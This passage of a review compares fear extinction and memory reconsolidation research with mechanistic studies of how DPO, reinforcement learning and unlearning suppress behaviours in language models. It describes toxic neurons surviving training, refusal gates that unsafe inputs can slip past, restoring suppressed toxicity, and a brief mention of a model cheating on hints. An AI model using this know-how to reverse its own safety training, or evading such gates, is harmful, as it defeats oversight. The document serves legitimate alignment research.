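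The hippocampus also appears to hold a trace of extinguished fear. In *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025) labeled hippocampal cells in rats during fear learning. Reactivating those cells with a drug after extinction brought back fear of the tone. Reactivating cells labeled during extinction instead prevented the relapse that silencing part of the thalamus otherwise caused.

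In *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019) found that extinction made the original fear cells in the hippocampus of mice less active and activated a second group of cells. Silencing the second group increased fear. This supports the idea of two competing memories. However, *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* suggests that the prefrontal cortex may have suppressed the fear cells first, and that the second group may have formed only as the mice came to recognize the place as safe. Under either explanation, part of the original memory trace survives.

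Stimulating the cells directly with light shows that they can still cause freezing, but not that the tone can still activate them. If extinction weakened only the connections that carry the tone's signal to those cells, light would still cause freezing. Some researchers call a memory trace a "silent engram" if artificial stimulation can activate it but natural cues cannot.

### Evidence for partial erasure

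An, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, found that connections from the thalamus to the lateral amygdala weakened in rats after fear extinction. The response of amygdala neurons per unit of stimulation was 5.3 in untrained rats and 8.8 after fear learning. It was 6.7 after one extinction session, 5.6 after two and 4.7 after three. The extinction groups did not differ significantly from one another, and none differed reliably from untrained rats.

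After one session, the tone activated neurons in a prefrontal region that helps suppress fear and a few "extinction neurons" in the amygdala (6 of the 130 neurons that An and colleagues recorded there). These signs of inhibition disappeared with further sessions. The researchers also destroyed many of the inhibitory cells that help hold back the amygdala's output, which impaired extinction after a single session but had no detectable effect after several.

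An and colleagues conclude that extinction works mainly through inhibition at first and mainly through erasure later. They acknowledge that fear has returned in other experiments even after several extinction sessions. They suggest that copies of the memory may survive elsewhere in the brain, or that the weakened connections may be rebuilt.

Changes in the physical structure of neurons also suggest that extinction partly reverses learning. *Fear conditioning and extinction induce opposing changes in dendritic spine remodeling* reports that in the motor cortex of mice, fear learning eliminated some dendritic spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive signals, and extinction produced new ones close to the lost sites. In the auditory cortex, fear learning added spines, and extinction preferentially removed these new spines. Extinction can therefore undo some of the changes that learning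 made while leaving enough of the memory for the response to return.

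## Experiments on memory reconsolidation

Extinction usually leaves at least part of the original memory in place. Some researchers have tried to change that memory by intervening just after an animal or a person recalls it. A new memory is fragile for some hours, until neurons make the proteins that stabilize it, a process called consolidation. According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, recalling a stable memory can make it fragile again, and the brain must then store it again. If so, a drug or a new experience in the hours after recall might alter or erase the memory.

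*Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes the first evidence of reconsolidation, a 1968 experiment by Misanin, Miller and Lewis. Rats learned that a noise came with a foot shock, and then received an electric current through the brain. The current disrupted the memory if it came right after training. A day later, it had no effect unless the researchers had just played the noise again, in which case the rats lost much of their fear.

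### Blocking protein synthesis after recall

Some laboratories could not repeat the 1968 result, and neuroscientists largely forgot it until Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux published a more precise version in 2000. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Rats heard a tone and received a foot shock in a single training session.
2. One day or 14 days later, the researchers played the tone without a shock, to make the rats recall it.
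3. Immediately afterward, they infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into the part of the amygdala thought to store this kind of fear.
4. They played the tone again later and measured how much the rats froze.

The conclusion depends on comparing rats that received the drug at different times, with or without the reminder.

| Reminder tone | Anisomycin | Fear 4 hours after the drug | Fear on later tests |
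|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Immediately after the tone | Normal | Strongly reduced |
| Yes | 6 hours after the tone | Not the point of this control | Normal |
| No | Without any recall | Not the point of this control | Normal |

The rats that received no reminder show that the drug did not simply damage the amygdala or disrupt any memory stored there. The treated rats froze normally at four hours, so they could still recognize the tone and respond to it, and the loss developed later. In *Memory traces unbound*, Nader points out that new memories also last for a few hours and then disappear if anisomycin blocks their storage.

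Nader also describes a similar experiment on the hippocampus. Rats received eight shocks in a chamber and returned to it for 90 seconds three days later. Infusing anisomycin into the hippocampus right after that visit left their fear intact at four hours but reduced it a day later. Another group waited 45 days, by which time rats no longer need the hippocampus to remember such a place. Rats whose hippocampus was then destroyed lost their fear only if they had just spent 90 seconds in the chamber, and the fear did not return with time or repeated testing.

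A reminder without a shock is also an extinction trial. In two studies that Nader discusses, animals given anisomycin after the reminder kept responding for longer than untreated ones, the opposite of the memory loss found in other studies. The reminder session in those two studies had been enough to produce extinction, and the drug apparently prevented the animals from storing what they had learned in it. In the studies that found memory loss, the reminder had caused no measurable extinction. The same drug can therefore weaken a response or preserve it, depending on what the animal learns during the reminder.

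### Extinction after a single reminder

If recall opens a memory to change, new information might alter it without a drug. Marie Monfils and colleagues tested this in rats in 2009. A day after fear training, the rats heard the tone once without a shock, then began extinction training ten minutes, one hour or six hours later. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, rats with a gap of ten minutes or one hour showed no spontaneous recovery, reinstatement or renewal. Fear returned in the rats with a six-hour gap, by which time the memory should have stabilized again.

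The result is surprising because ordinary extinction also begins with a tone without a shock. This procedure differs mainly in the pause after the first tone. Monfils and colleagues proposed that the pause gives the memory time to become unstable, so that the later tones revise it instead of creating a competing memory.

Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, reported the same effect in people. Participants saw two colored squares, one of which came with a mild shock to the wrist on 38% of its appearances. The researchers measured fear by comparing skin conductance, which rises with sweating, between the two squares. The next day, 20 people saw the shock square once as a reminder and began extinction ten minutes later, 23 began it six hours after the reminder, and 22 began it without a reminder. On the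 third day, fear had returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group.

About a year later, 19 of the 65 participants came back and received four shocks without warning. Fear returned in the 11 from the other two groups, but not in the eight from the ten-minute group. In a second experiment, 18 people learned to fear two squares and were reminded of only one. After new shocks, fear returned only for the square they had not been reminded of, which suggested that the procedure had changed one specific memory.

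The study became influential, partly because it suggested a simple treatment for traumatic memories, but its evidence has not held up. In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat the first experiment, using a plan the journal had reviewed in advance. About three quarters of their first 35 participants failed the published criteria for having learned and then lost the fear, whereas the original report gave an exclusion rate of 8%.

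*The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020) reports that the original researchers dropped about half of everyone enrolled, many through what the lead author called "a judgment call". This emerged when the replication team asked for the original data. The six exclusions in the 2010 report covered only people who had finished all three days. A reanalysis produced anything like the published pattern only with the exclusions actually used, and not with the published criteria, a later corrected version or no exclusions. Even with the exclusions actually used, the groups did not differ significantly in how much fear returned. The reanalysis also failed to reproduce the main statistical result of the second experiment.

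The replication used criteria that matched the original team's choices as closely as possible. Chalkia and colleagues recruited 246 people to obtain two groups of 62, only one of which received a reminder ten minutes before extinction. The reminder did not protect against the return of fear. The replication is a much better test than the original because it had nearly three times as many people in the same two groups. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect.

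Other results in humans tend to agree with this. *Reconsolidation in a human fear conditioning study* (2013) used pictures that people readily fear and did not find the benefit. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) reports that only a minority of later studies have replicated it.

The animal evidence is more evenly divided. Chalkia and colleagues name six successful replications of the rat experiment and six failures. One success, *Learned together, extinguished apart*, found that the procedure also prevented spontaneous recovery when the cue was a light instead of a tone. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues found no significant benefit for fear memories in animals, but a large one for memories of rewards. In humans, it found a small to moderate benefit for fear memories, though smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The procedure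 may therefore have a real effect in some settings, but it does not reliably erase fear.

Even when a reminder before extinction keeps fear from returning, the reason may not be reconsolidation. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) reports three experiments with 57, 79 and 75 people. The reminder prevented fear from returning shortly afterward, much sooner than a failure to store the memory again should take effect. In Nader's rats, for example, fear was still normal at four hours. The early benefit disappeared when the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. This looks more like suppression of the fear than a change to the stored memory.

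### Propranolol

Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people, so researchers turned to propranolol, a common heart medicine that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. In 2009, Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet gave it to volunteers before reminding them of a picture that had been paired with electric shocks. A day later, the picture no longer made them startle more strongly at a loud noise, and the stronger startle did not return after new shocks. But the volunteers still expected a shock when they saw the picture, so the treatment had removed at most their emotional reaction.

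Later attempts have often failed. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* found no effect of propranolol on fear of spider or gun pictures. Trials in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder have had mixed results, according to *Mapping memory at scale*, a 2026 review.

*Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments with propranolol, anisomycin and two other drugs that interfere with protein synthesis, including an exact replication of an earlier success with propranolol. None of the drugs reduced the rats' fear of the tone. Most of the experiments were too small to be convincing alone, with 5 to 14 rats per group, but the combined data were about ten times as likely if the drugs had no effect as if they weakened the memory.

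These results do not directly contradict the 2000 experiment, because Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body instead of the amygdala. Nader had warned that a drug given this way might reach the brain too late, since a recalled memory seems to stabilize faster than a new one. The drugs clearly had some effects, since three of them slowed weight gain and one, cycloheximide, impaired memory of extinction. But cycloheximide given right after fear training made the rats freeze more, when it should have weakened the new memory. The experiments therefore did not show that the drug could block the storage of fear.

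However, earlier studies had reported large effects with the same drugs and kind of injection. Luyten and colleagues knew of no published failure under standard conditions with rodents and tones, which would be odd if other laboratories failed as often as theirs did. A likely explanation is that other failures went unpublished. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of publication bias in studies of fear of places, and *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* reports a further series of null results.

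Recent experiments still find that drugs given around the time of recall can reduce later fear. In *Ayahuasca Impairs Fear Memory Reconsolidation and Promotes Rapid Structural Plasticity* (2026), rodents froze less on a later test if they had received ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, either 20 minutes before recalling a fear or three hours after. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention*, Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025) studied 69 people with a spider phobia, who faced a tarantula and then took propranolol or a placebo. Propranolol was followed by a lasting reduction in fear only in people who met a spider again within days. If the drug had erased the fear, the second meeting should not have mattered. Perhaps the drug made that meeting less frightening, and people then learned from it that they could cope.

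### Which memories become unstable

Defenders of reconsolidation explain many of the failures by saying that recall does not always make a memory unstable. The main proposed limits, which they call boundary conditions, are the memory's age, its strength and how surprising the reminder is.

Age does not always protect a memory, since rats lost memories that were 14 days old in one experiment and 45 days old in another. Strength may matter more. *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition* (Campbell, Kochli and colleagues, 2021) describes strong memories as resistant to reconsolidation. The study used ten pairings of tone and shock to produce a strong memory, whereas Nader and colleagues had used much briefer training.

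Surprise is supposed to matter because a memory needs revising only when it leads to a wrong prediction, so a reminder that goes exactly as expected should leave the memory unchanged. But after too many surprises, the animal may start a new memory instead, as in latent-cause theory. The old memory would become unstable only in a range between these extremes, and the limits of that range would depend on the earlier training. For instance, a single tone without a shock is a clear surprise after training with shocks on every trial, but hardly surprising after shocks on 38% of trials, the rate in Schiller and colleagues' experiment.

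This could explain why small differences in procedure matter, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. *Fear not*, a 2019 review, notes that researchers usually identify a boundary condition when a treatment fails to cause amnesia. If they then use the boundary to explain the failure, the reasoning is circular. The problem is worst in human studies because, as *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* points out, nobody can directly observe a memory becoming unstable in a person's brain.

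Boundary conditions would be more convincing if they predicted new results. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) reports a failed attempt by a University of Amsterdam laboratory to repeat its own earlier demonstration of when a reminder destabilizes a memory. The control groups had not clearly retained the fear, so the experiment could not show whether the proposed boundary was wrong. Boundary conditions also do little to explain the result of Chalkia and colleagues' replication, because it copied the procedure that had supposedly worked.

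### Lost memory or failed retrieval

If a treatment makes a fear disappear, the memory might be gone, or it might still be stored even though the usual cue no longer retrieves it. Experiments on chicks provided early support for the second possibility. According to Nader, chicks given a drug after a reminder seemed to forget what they had learned to avoid, but their memory could recover on later tests. The researchers concluded that the drug had impaired retrieval.

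Other memories have not returned, including those of the rats with hippocampal damage. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* reports that anisomycin after recall prevented both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, which suggests that the drug changed the original memory. This is better evidence of loss than a single test in which the animal shows no fear, but it covers only the cues the experimenters tried, and a silent engram would produce the same results.

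The return of a memory is not decisive either, because a reminder shock or some retraining may only have strengthened a weak remnant of it, as with partial unlearning in extinction.

A more specific version of the retrieval account treats the drug as a context. An animal that stores a recalled memory again while drugged may later need the same internal state to retrieve it, so without the drug it would seem to have forgotten. This account can explain every result in Nader, Schafe and LeDoux's experiment. Rats that received no reminder did not store the memory again under the drug, and rats treated six hours after the reminder had already finished storing it. Rats treated right after the reminder might still have frozen at four hours because some of the drug's effects remained, and stopped freezing once those effects had worn off.

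Giving the animal the drug again just before the test can help distinguish the two accounts, because it should bring back a memory tied to the drug but not a lost one. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, note that fear has returned in animals given potent amnesia-causing drugs a second time. In those cases at least, the treatment had not destroyed the memory. Its return resembles renewal, with the drug state serving as the context instead of a chamber. In their own study of people, propranolol reduced fear only temporarily, so there was no lasting amnesia for a second dose to reverse.

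## What inspection of penalized models finds

Several groups have inspected models trained, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), to stop a behavior. They generally find that the parts of the network behind the old behavior are still there, but they disagree about what keeps those parts from producing it. Researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial network, compare them before and after training, and change any of them to see what happens. This allows a more complete search than neuroscientists can make for a suppressed memory, since they can label and stimulate only some of the cells involved.

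### Tools for reading a network

In a language model, each token has an internal vector, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Its final version determines the logits. Much of what the layers add comes from neurons, and each neuron has two sets of weights, a key and a value:

contribution of a neuron = activation × value vector

activation = f(internal vector · key vector)

The dot product in the second line is large when the internal vector points the same way as the key. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron adds the value vector when it is active.

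Training can therefore reduce a neuron's activation without changing its key or value. If the dot product of the key and the internal vector is 2, the activation is about 1.95. If earlier layers shift the internal vector so that the dot product falls to 0.5, the activation drops to about 0.35, and the neuron contributes less than a fifth of what it did before.

Researchers mainly use four tools to find such neurons and test what they do:

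- Trained probes supply a direction, so researchers can look for neurons whose value vectors point the same way.
- Projection onto the vocabulary compares an internal vector with the vector of each token, which shows the words it makes more likely.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another and measures how the output changes.
- Pruning deletes neurons or weights and measures what the network can still do.

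Probes and projections show what information is present. Patching and pruning test whether it affects the output.

### Small models with known tasks

Researchers can more easily tell whether a capability survived when they know exactly what the model had learned. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count how often the letters a, b and c appeared in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only b. In some versions, every training string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one.

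Models that had rarely practiced counting b took this shortcut. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a and worsened its count of b. A probe could still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition on top of an intact capability a "wrapper".

The old capability may have survived here because the new task depended on it. The researchers also built a network directly from a counting program so they could see which letters it attended to. It stopped attending to the old letter only when fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and the data contained no shortcut. They also define a capability generously, as any case where a simple linear readout from any layer gives the right answer, even if the model never uses that answer.

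A second experiment was closer to suppressing an unwanted behavior. The researchers trained models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. Finally, they taught twists to these models again, and to a control model whose original training had contained none. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the most effective of the three methods.

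| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started with twists in 12% of stories, so incomplete suppression does not explain why twists returned faster in the first two. This is good evidence of savings, although almost every reported percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples of stories. The other two methods had left twists in 31 to 69% of stories before retraining.

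Counting models whose original training had included plenty of practice with b relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had used the shortcut took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control that had first learned to count b. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, with no penalty on the old behavior.

### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined a version of GPT-2 Medium trained against toxic language. GPT-2 Medium is an older OpenAI model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. A probe trained on over half a million online comments distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. The researchers selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most closely in the probe's direction. When projected onto the vocabulary, the top vectors mostly promoted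 insults, swearing and sexual terms.

To check that these neurons contributed to toxic output, they subtracted one neuron's value vector from the model's final internal vector while it generated text. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

The researchers next used DPO to train the model to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs of continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

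The weights had hardly changed. Every parameter, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. But the toxic neurons were now less active on the same prompts.

Lee and colleagues traced the drop to a shift in the internal vector, which now pointed less toward the toxic neurons' keys. Many changes in earlier layers produced this shift. Each was negligible alone, but they added up because they pushed the vector in the same direction.

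Most of the value vectors in the earlier layers moved in the direction opposite to the shift, yet still contributed to it. The function f gives most inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero, and multiplying a negative activation by a change in the opposite direction gives a small push in the direction of the shift. Much of the shift DPO produced therefore came from neurons that were nearly inactive on these prompts.

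The researchers could also restore the original level of toxicity, which confirmed that the surviving parts still worked. This is gating in the sense used here, and the shift is the gate.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later found this account incomplete in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained four models with DPO and tested whether lower activations in toxic neurons could explain the drop in toxicity. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average levels after DPO. If lowering these activations was the main mechanism, the patched model should have produced almost as little toxic text as the DPO-trained one.

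| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | After patching 256 neurons | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

GPT-2's scores differ from those in the earlier study because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers. In every model, most of the reduction came from somewhere else.

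Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the network. Between 52 and 58% of neurons pushed less toward toxicity afterward and the rest pushed more, so much of the change canceled out and left a modest net reduction. The neurons that contributed to the reduction either had value vectors pointing toward toxicity and became less active, or had value vectors pointing away from it and became more active.

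When the researchers patched all the neurons that pushed less toward toxicity after DPO, the toxicity score fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 and 0.138 in Mistral, below the level DPO had reached. It fell to 0.278 in Llama and 0.260 in Gemma, slightly above DPO's level. The researchers had selected these neurons because they changed in the right direction, so the result is weaker support than it seems.

A second experiment avoided that problem by not using the DPO-trained models. The researchers adjusted the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on how the neuron's value vector aligned with the probe. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia continuations less well. Since no weights changed, a small, widespread shift in activations can suppress most of a behavior while leaving everything that produced it in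 place.

The study's patches used average activations, so they can't show whether the inhibition switches on only in certain contexts. The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction, but when the researchers split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pushed toward toxicity along one and away from it along another, and the neurons no longer fell into clear groups.

All three studies give evidence that the original parts persist, but they differ on where the inhibition is. Jain, Kirk and colleagues found it in a handful of neurons. Lee and colleagues found a shift that built up across many layers, but they thought it worked by quieting a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues found that the shift's effects were also spread through most of the network.

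Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO makes small changes spread across the model because its loss keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy, whereas ordinary fine-tuning allows large local changes. They did not test this, and the studies also differ in model size and the behavior they examined.

Pruning a few neurons can expose a localized gate but would probably miss one spread over half the network. Yang and colleagues suspect that a spread-out gate is fragile, because a small disturbance anywhere might weaken it. But it might equally be robust to damage in any one place, and their experiments do not show which is true.

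### Separating harmful from harmless requests

A chatbot's safety training must suppress answers to only some requests, so any gate it creates must depend on the input. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this with artificial data in which each input combined an operation with an object. These combinations stand in for requests like designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs, which are harmless, and designing a bomb, which is not. Small models first learned to carry out all the operations. Safety training then taught them to give an empty response to the unsafe combinations.

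The researchers compared supervised training on the empty responses, DPO, and a form of unlearning that directly penalizes the unwanted answer. After all three, safe and unsafe inputs produced separate clusters of activations, especially in the deeper layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training.

To find the cause, they subtracted the old weights of a layer from the new ones:

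new weights = old weights + change

The change to the weights strongly affected unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones. Its output was also mostly in directions that the old weights did not use. For example, suppose the output is two numbers, and the old weights can affect only the first. A safe input gives (1, 0) both before and after training, while an unsafe input gives (1, 0) before and (1, 1) after. Later layers can use the second number to produce a refusal, but the first still holds the result of the old computation.

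Exaggerating the change from safety training made a supervised model refuse more reliably without harming its performance on safe inputs, so the change helps cause refusals. When an unsafe input got past the safety training, it produced activations similar to those of a safe input, and the change had little effect on it. This would be expected if the change acts as a gate that depends on recognizing unsafe inputs.

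The researchers found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but this evidence is less specific. They compared Meta's chat models with versions that had no chat training, so general instruction-following training could account for some of the differences.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, made a closer comparison by giving extra safety training to an instruction-following Llama 3.1 8B model. The average harmfulness score of its responses to disguised harmful requests fell from 0.65 to 0.05. One main direction of change in the model's internal vectors predicted whether it would refuse. Several smaller directions responded to cues such as role-playing or a fictional setting, and some strengthened or weakened the main one.

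Comparing a model before and after training reveals only what training changed. Pan and colleagues point out that training may not need to update a feature the model already had, such as the ability to recognize toxic content, so that feature would not appear in the comparison. The method is therefore better at finding a gate than at showing what it gates.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

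The studies discussed so far used DPO, unlearning or supervised training, but the clearest negative updates occur in reinforcement learning. Two recent studies compared models' activations before and after reinforcement learning, using tools that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left most of the original model's features in place, while supervised fine-tuning created many new ones and erased others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features across 13 checkpoints of GRPO training. The changes were gradual, occurred mainly near the output, and were concentrated in about ten features, some of which became much weaker.

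A drop in a feature's average activation is not enough to determine whether a behavior was removed or only gated, because the average would fall whether training had damaged the computation behind the feature or had only cut off its input. The suppressed features also related to things like the objects and units in a problem, so they provide little evidence about a specific behavior that training was meant to penalize.

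In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied a behavior close to the hint-following in He and colleagues' cheating experiment. Their models often abandoned a correct answer when the prompt contained a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, the researchers reset the outputs of eight selected attention heads to their values without the cue. This reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%.

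These heads already existed in the pretrained models. The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons, but it seems to have done so largely by changing how earlier layers fed the existing circuit. The researchers swapped the attention patterns of six earlier layers between the versions of a model from before and after that stage. With one kind of cue, the swap moved each version 61 to 73% of the way toward the other's sensitivity to that cue.

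In Gupta and colleagues' study, training strengthened the behavior instead of penalizing it. If penalties have the opposite effect on the same earlier layers, a model could stop following hints while keeping the whole circuit for doing so. This is a plausible explanation of He and colleagues' penalized model, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it.

Findings about DPO may not carry over to other methods. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using probes to test how easily the models' activations could be used to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. GRPO generally made this easier and PPO changed little, while DPO made it harder in two of the three models. The effects also varied by model family.

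The models were trained on general preference data, and most methods barely changed their scores on a standard conversation test. The differences between the models show that methods with similar results can change a network's internals in different ways, but they don't show how any of the methods affects a strongly penalized behavior.

### What unchanged weights can show

Finding the original weights in place is good evidence against complete removal, since the model would not have to relearn the machinery that remains, but it does not show that the behavior could easily return. A network's output depends on how its parts work together, and in the GPT-2 results, tiny coordinated changes had a large effect on it. A toxic neuron with its original key and value has no effect if nothing activates it, and inspecting that neuron alone cannot reveal how much retraining would reactivate it.

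Parts can also persist because other tasks need them. For example, a network needs some representation of insults to understand an abusive message. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that the presence of information in a network supports only limited conclusions. Of the studies that looked for surviving parts, only the one on story twists included a network that had never learned the behavior. That study measured relearning as well as internal activity.

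The training set-up can make persistence almost inevitable. GPT-2 was trained on only about 6,000 pairs, probably far too few for the slow drift that eventually scrambled unused features in the grammar experiments. Sinha and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so the original weights stay the same even if the behavior changes.

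DPO itself may account for some of the stability. It favors the preferred answer as well as penalizing the rejected one, and its reference copy discourages large departures from the starting model. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the updates from the two answers partly cancel, which leaves many weights nearly unchanged. In their experiments on GPT-2, DPO interfered with other tasks up to 35 times less than supervised fine-tuning. A penalty without a matching preferred answer would lack this cancellation and might change the model more.

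The closest test so far suggests that a pure penalty does not change a model much more than DPO does. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with negative preference optimization, which is closer to a pure penalty. On a sample toxic text in GPT-2 Small, both methods made small changes spread over many tokens and layers. Across all the toxic texts, both changed the neurons that pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity more than they changed neutral neurons, which fits the two-sided pattern that Yang and colleagues described.

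REPO, the researchers' own method, trains a model until a classifier cannot reliably distinguish toxic from harmless text using the model's internal activity. It made larger changes, concentrated in the deeper layers and on the toxic words themselves. The difference also appeared in a relearning test on GPT-2 Medium, which had a toxicity score of 0.513 before any of these treatments.

| Method | Toxicity after treatment | Toxicity after relearning |
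|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.230 | 0.377 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 |

Toxicity rose by about 0.13 to 0.15 for the two methods that act on output probabilities and by about 0.09 for REPO, so larger internal changes went with less recovery in this model. But without a version of GPT-2 that had never learned toxic language, we can't tell from these figures how close any of the three methods came to removing the behavior.

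## Unlearning experiments as a test of negative updates

Unlearning experiments test fairly directly what a penalty can remove, because researchers choose which text a model should lose and can check for it afterward. The simplest method, gradient ascent, only penalizes that text. It can stop a language model from producing the text, but in most tests part of the knowledge remains in the model. Gradient ascent provably works in some small networks, under conditions that language data rarely meets.

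### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training makes a text more likely by raising its log-probability. Gradient ascent reverses this for a chosen collection of texts, the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, write the loss as

loss = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives text y after prompt x. Minimizing this loss makes y less likely, and each training step moves the weights by

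−step × (the direction that makes y more likely)

This is a negative update with the advantage fixed at −1. It is close to a pure penalty because it has no reward, no baseline and no preferred answer.

Gradient ascent is also unstable. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can always push it lower. Unlike the expected push in reinforcement learning, this push does not fade as the text becomes rare.

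Suppose two options start out equally likely and the step size is 1. Ten steps of gradient ascent reduce the penalized option's probability to less than one in 80 million. Ten steps of reinforcement learning, each using the average update with a reward difference of 1, reduce it only to about 6%.

The texts being unlearned share weights with everything else the model knows, so updates that never shrink eventually damage the whole model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports that gradient ascent on memorized passages raised Pythia-70M's perplexity on other text from 191 to 10,199. A perplexity of 191 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 191 equally likely tokens.

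Some of the damage comes from penalizing words that don't reveal the fact being unlearned. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that the author of an invented book was born in 1988. Gradient ascent penalizes "The author of" along with the year, although the model needs those words in other texts. Developers therefore often add a second term to the loss, which trains the model to keep its behavior on a retain set of other texts. This limits the damage, but the training then no longer consists only of a penalty.

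### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the penalty as the text becomes less likely. Its loss is

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

The symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss, and apart from a constant factor this is that loss with the preferred answer left out. It can never fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by

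weight = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

The weight is 1 at the start. If β is 0.1, it drops to 0.54 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, and to 0.013 after a fall of 50 nats. The text can still become less likely without limit, but Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than ascent. On Pythia-70M, NPO did far less damage than ascent but still more than doubled perplexity, to 491.

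The constant β also determines how closely NPO resembles reinforcement learning. If β is 1 and the text is already rare, the weight is about 2π/π_ref, so it shrinks in proportion to the text's probability, as the expected penalty does when a model learns from its own samples. With a smaller β, the penalty lasts much longer.

Like DPO, both methods still penalize a fixed set of wordings, whereas reinforcement learning penalizes the model's own samples. Unlearning therefore penalizes a narrower set of outputs than reinforcement learning does, though more strongly.

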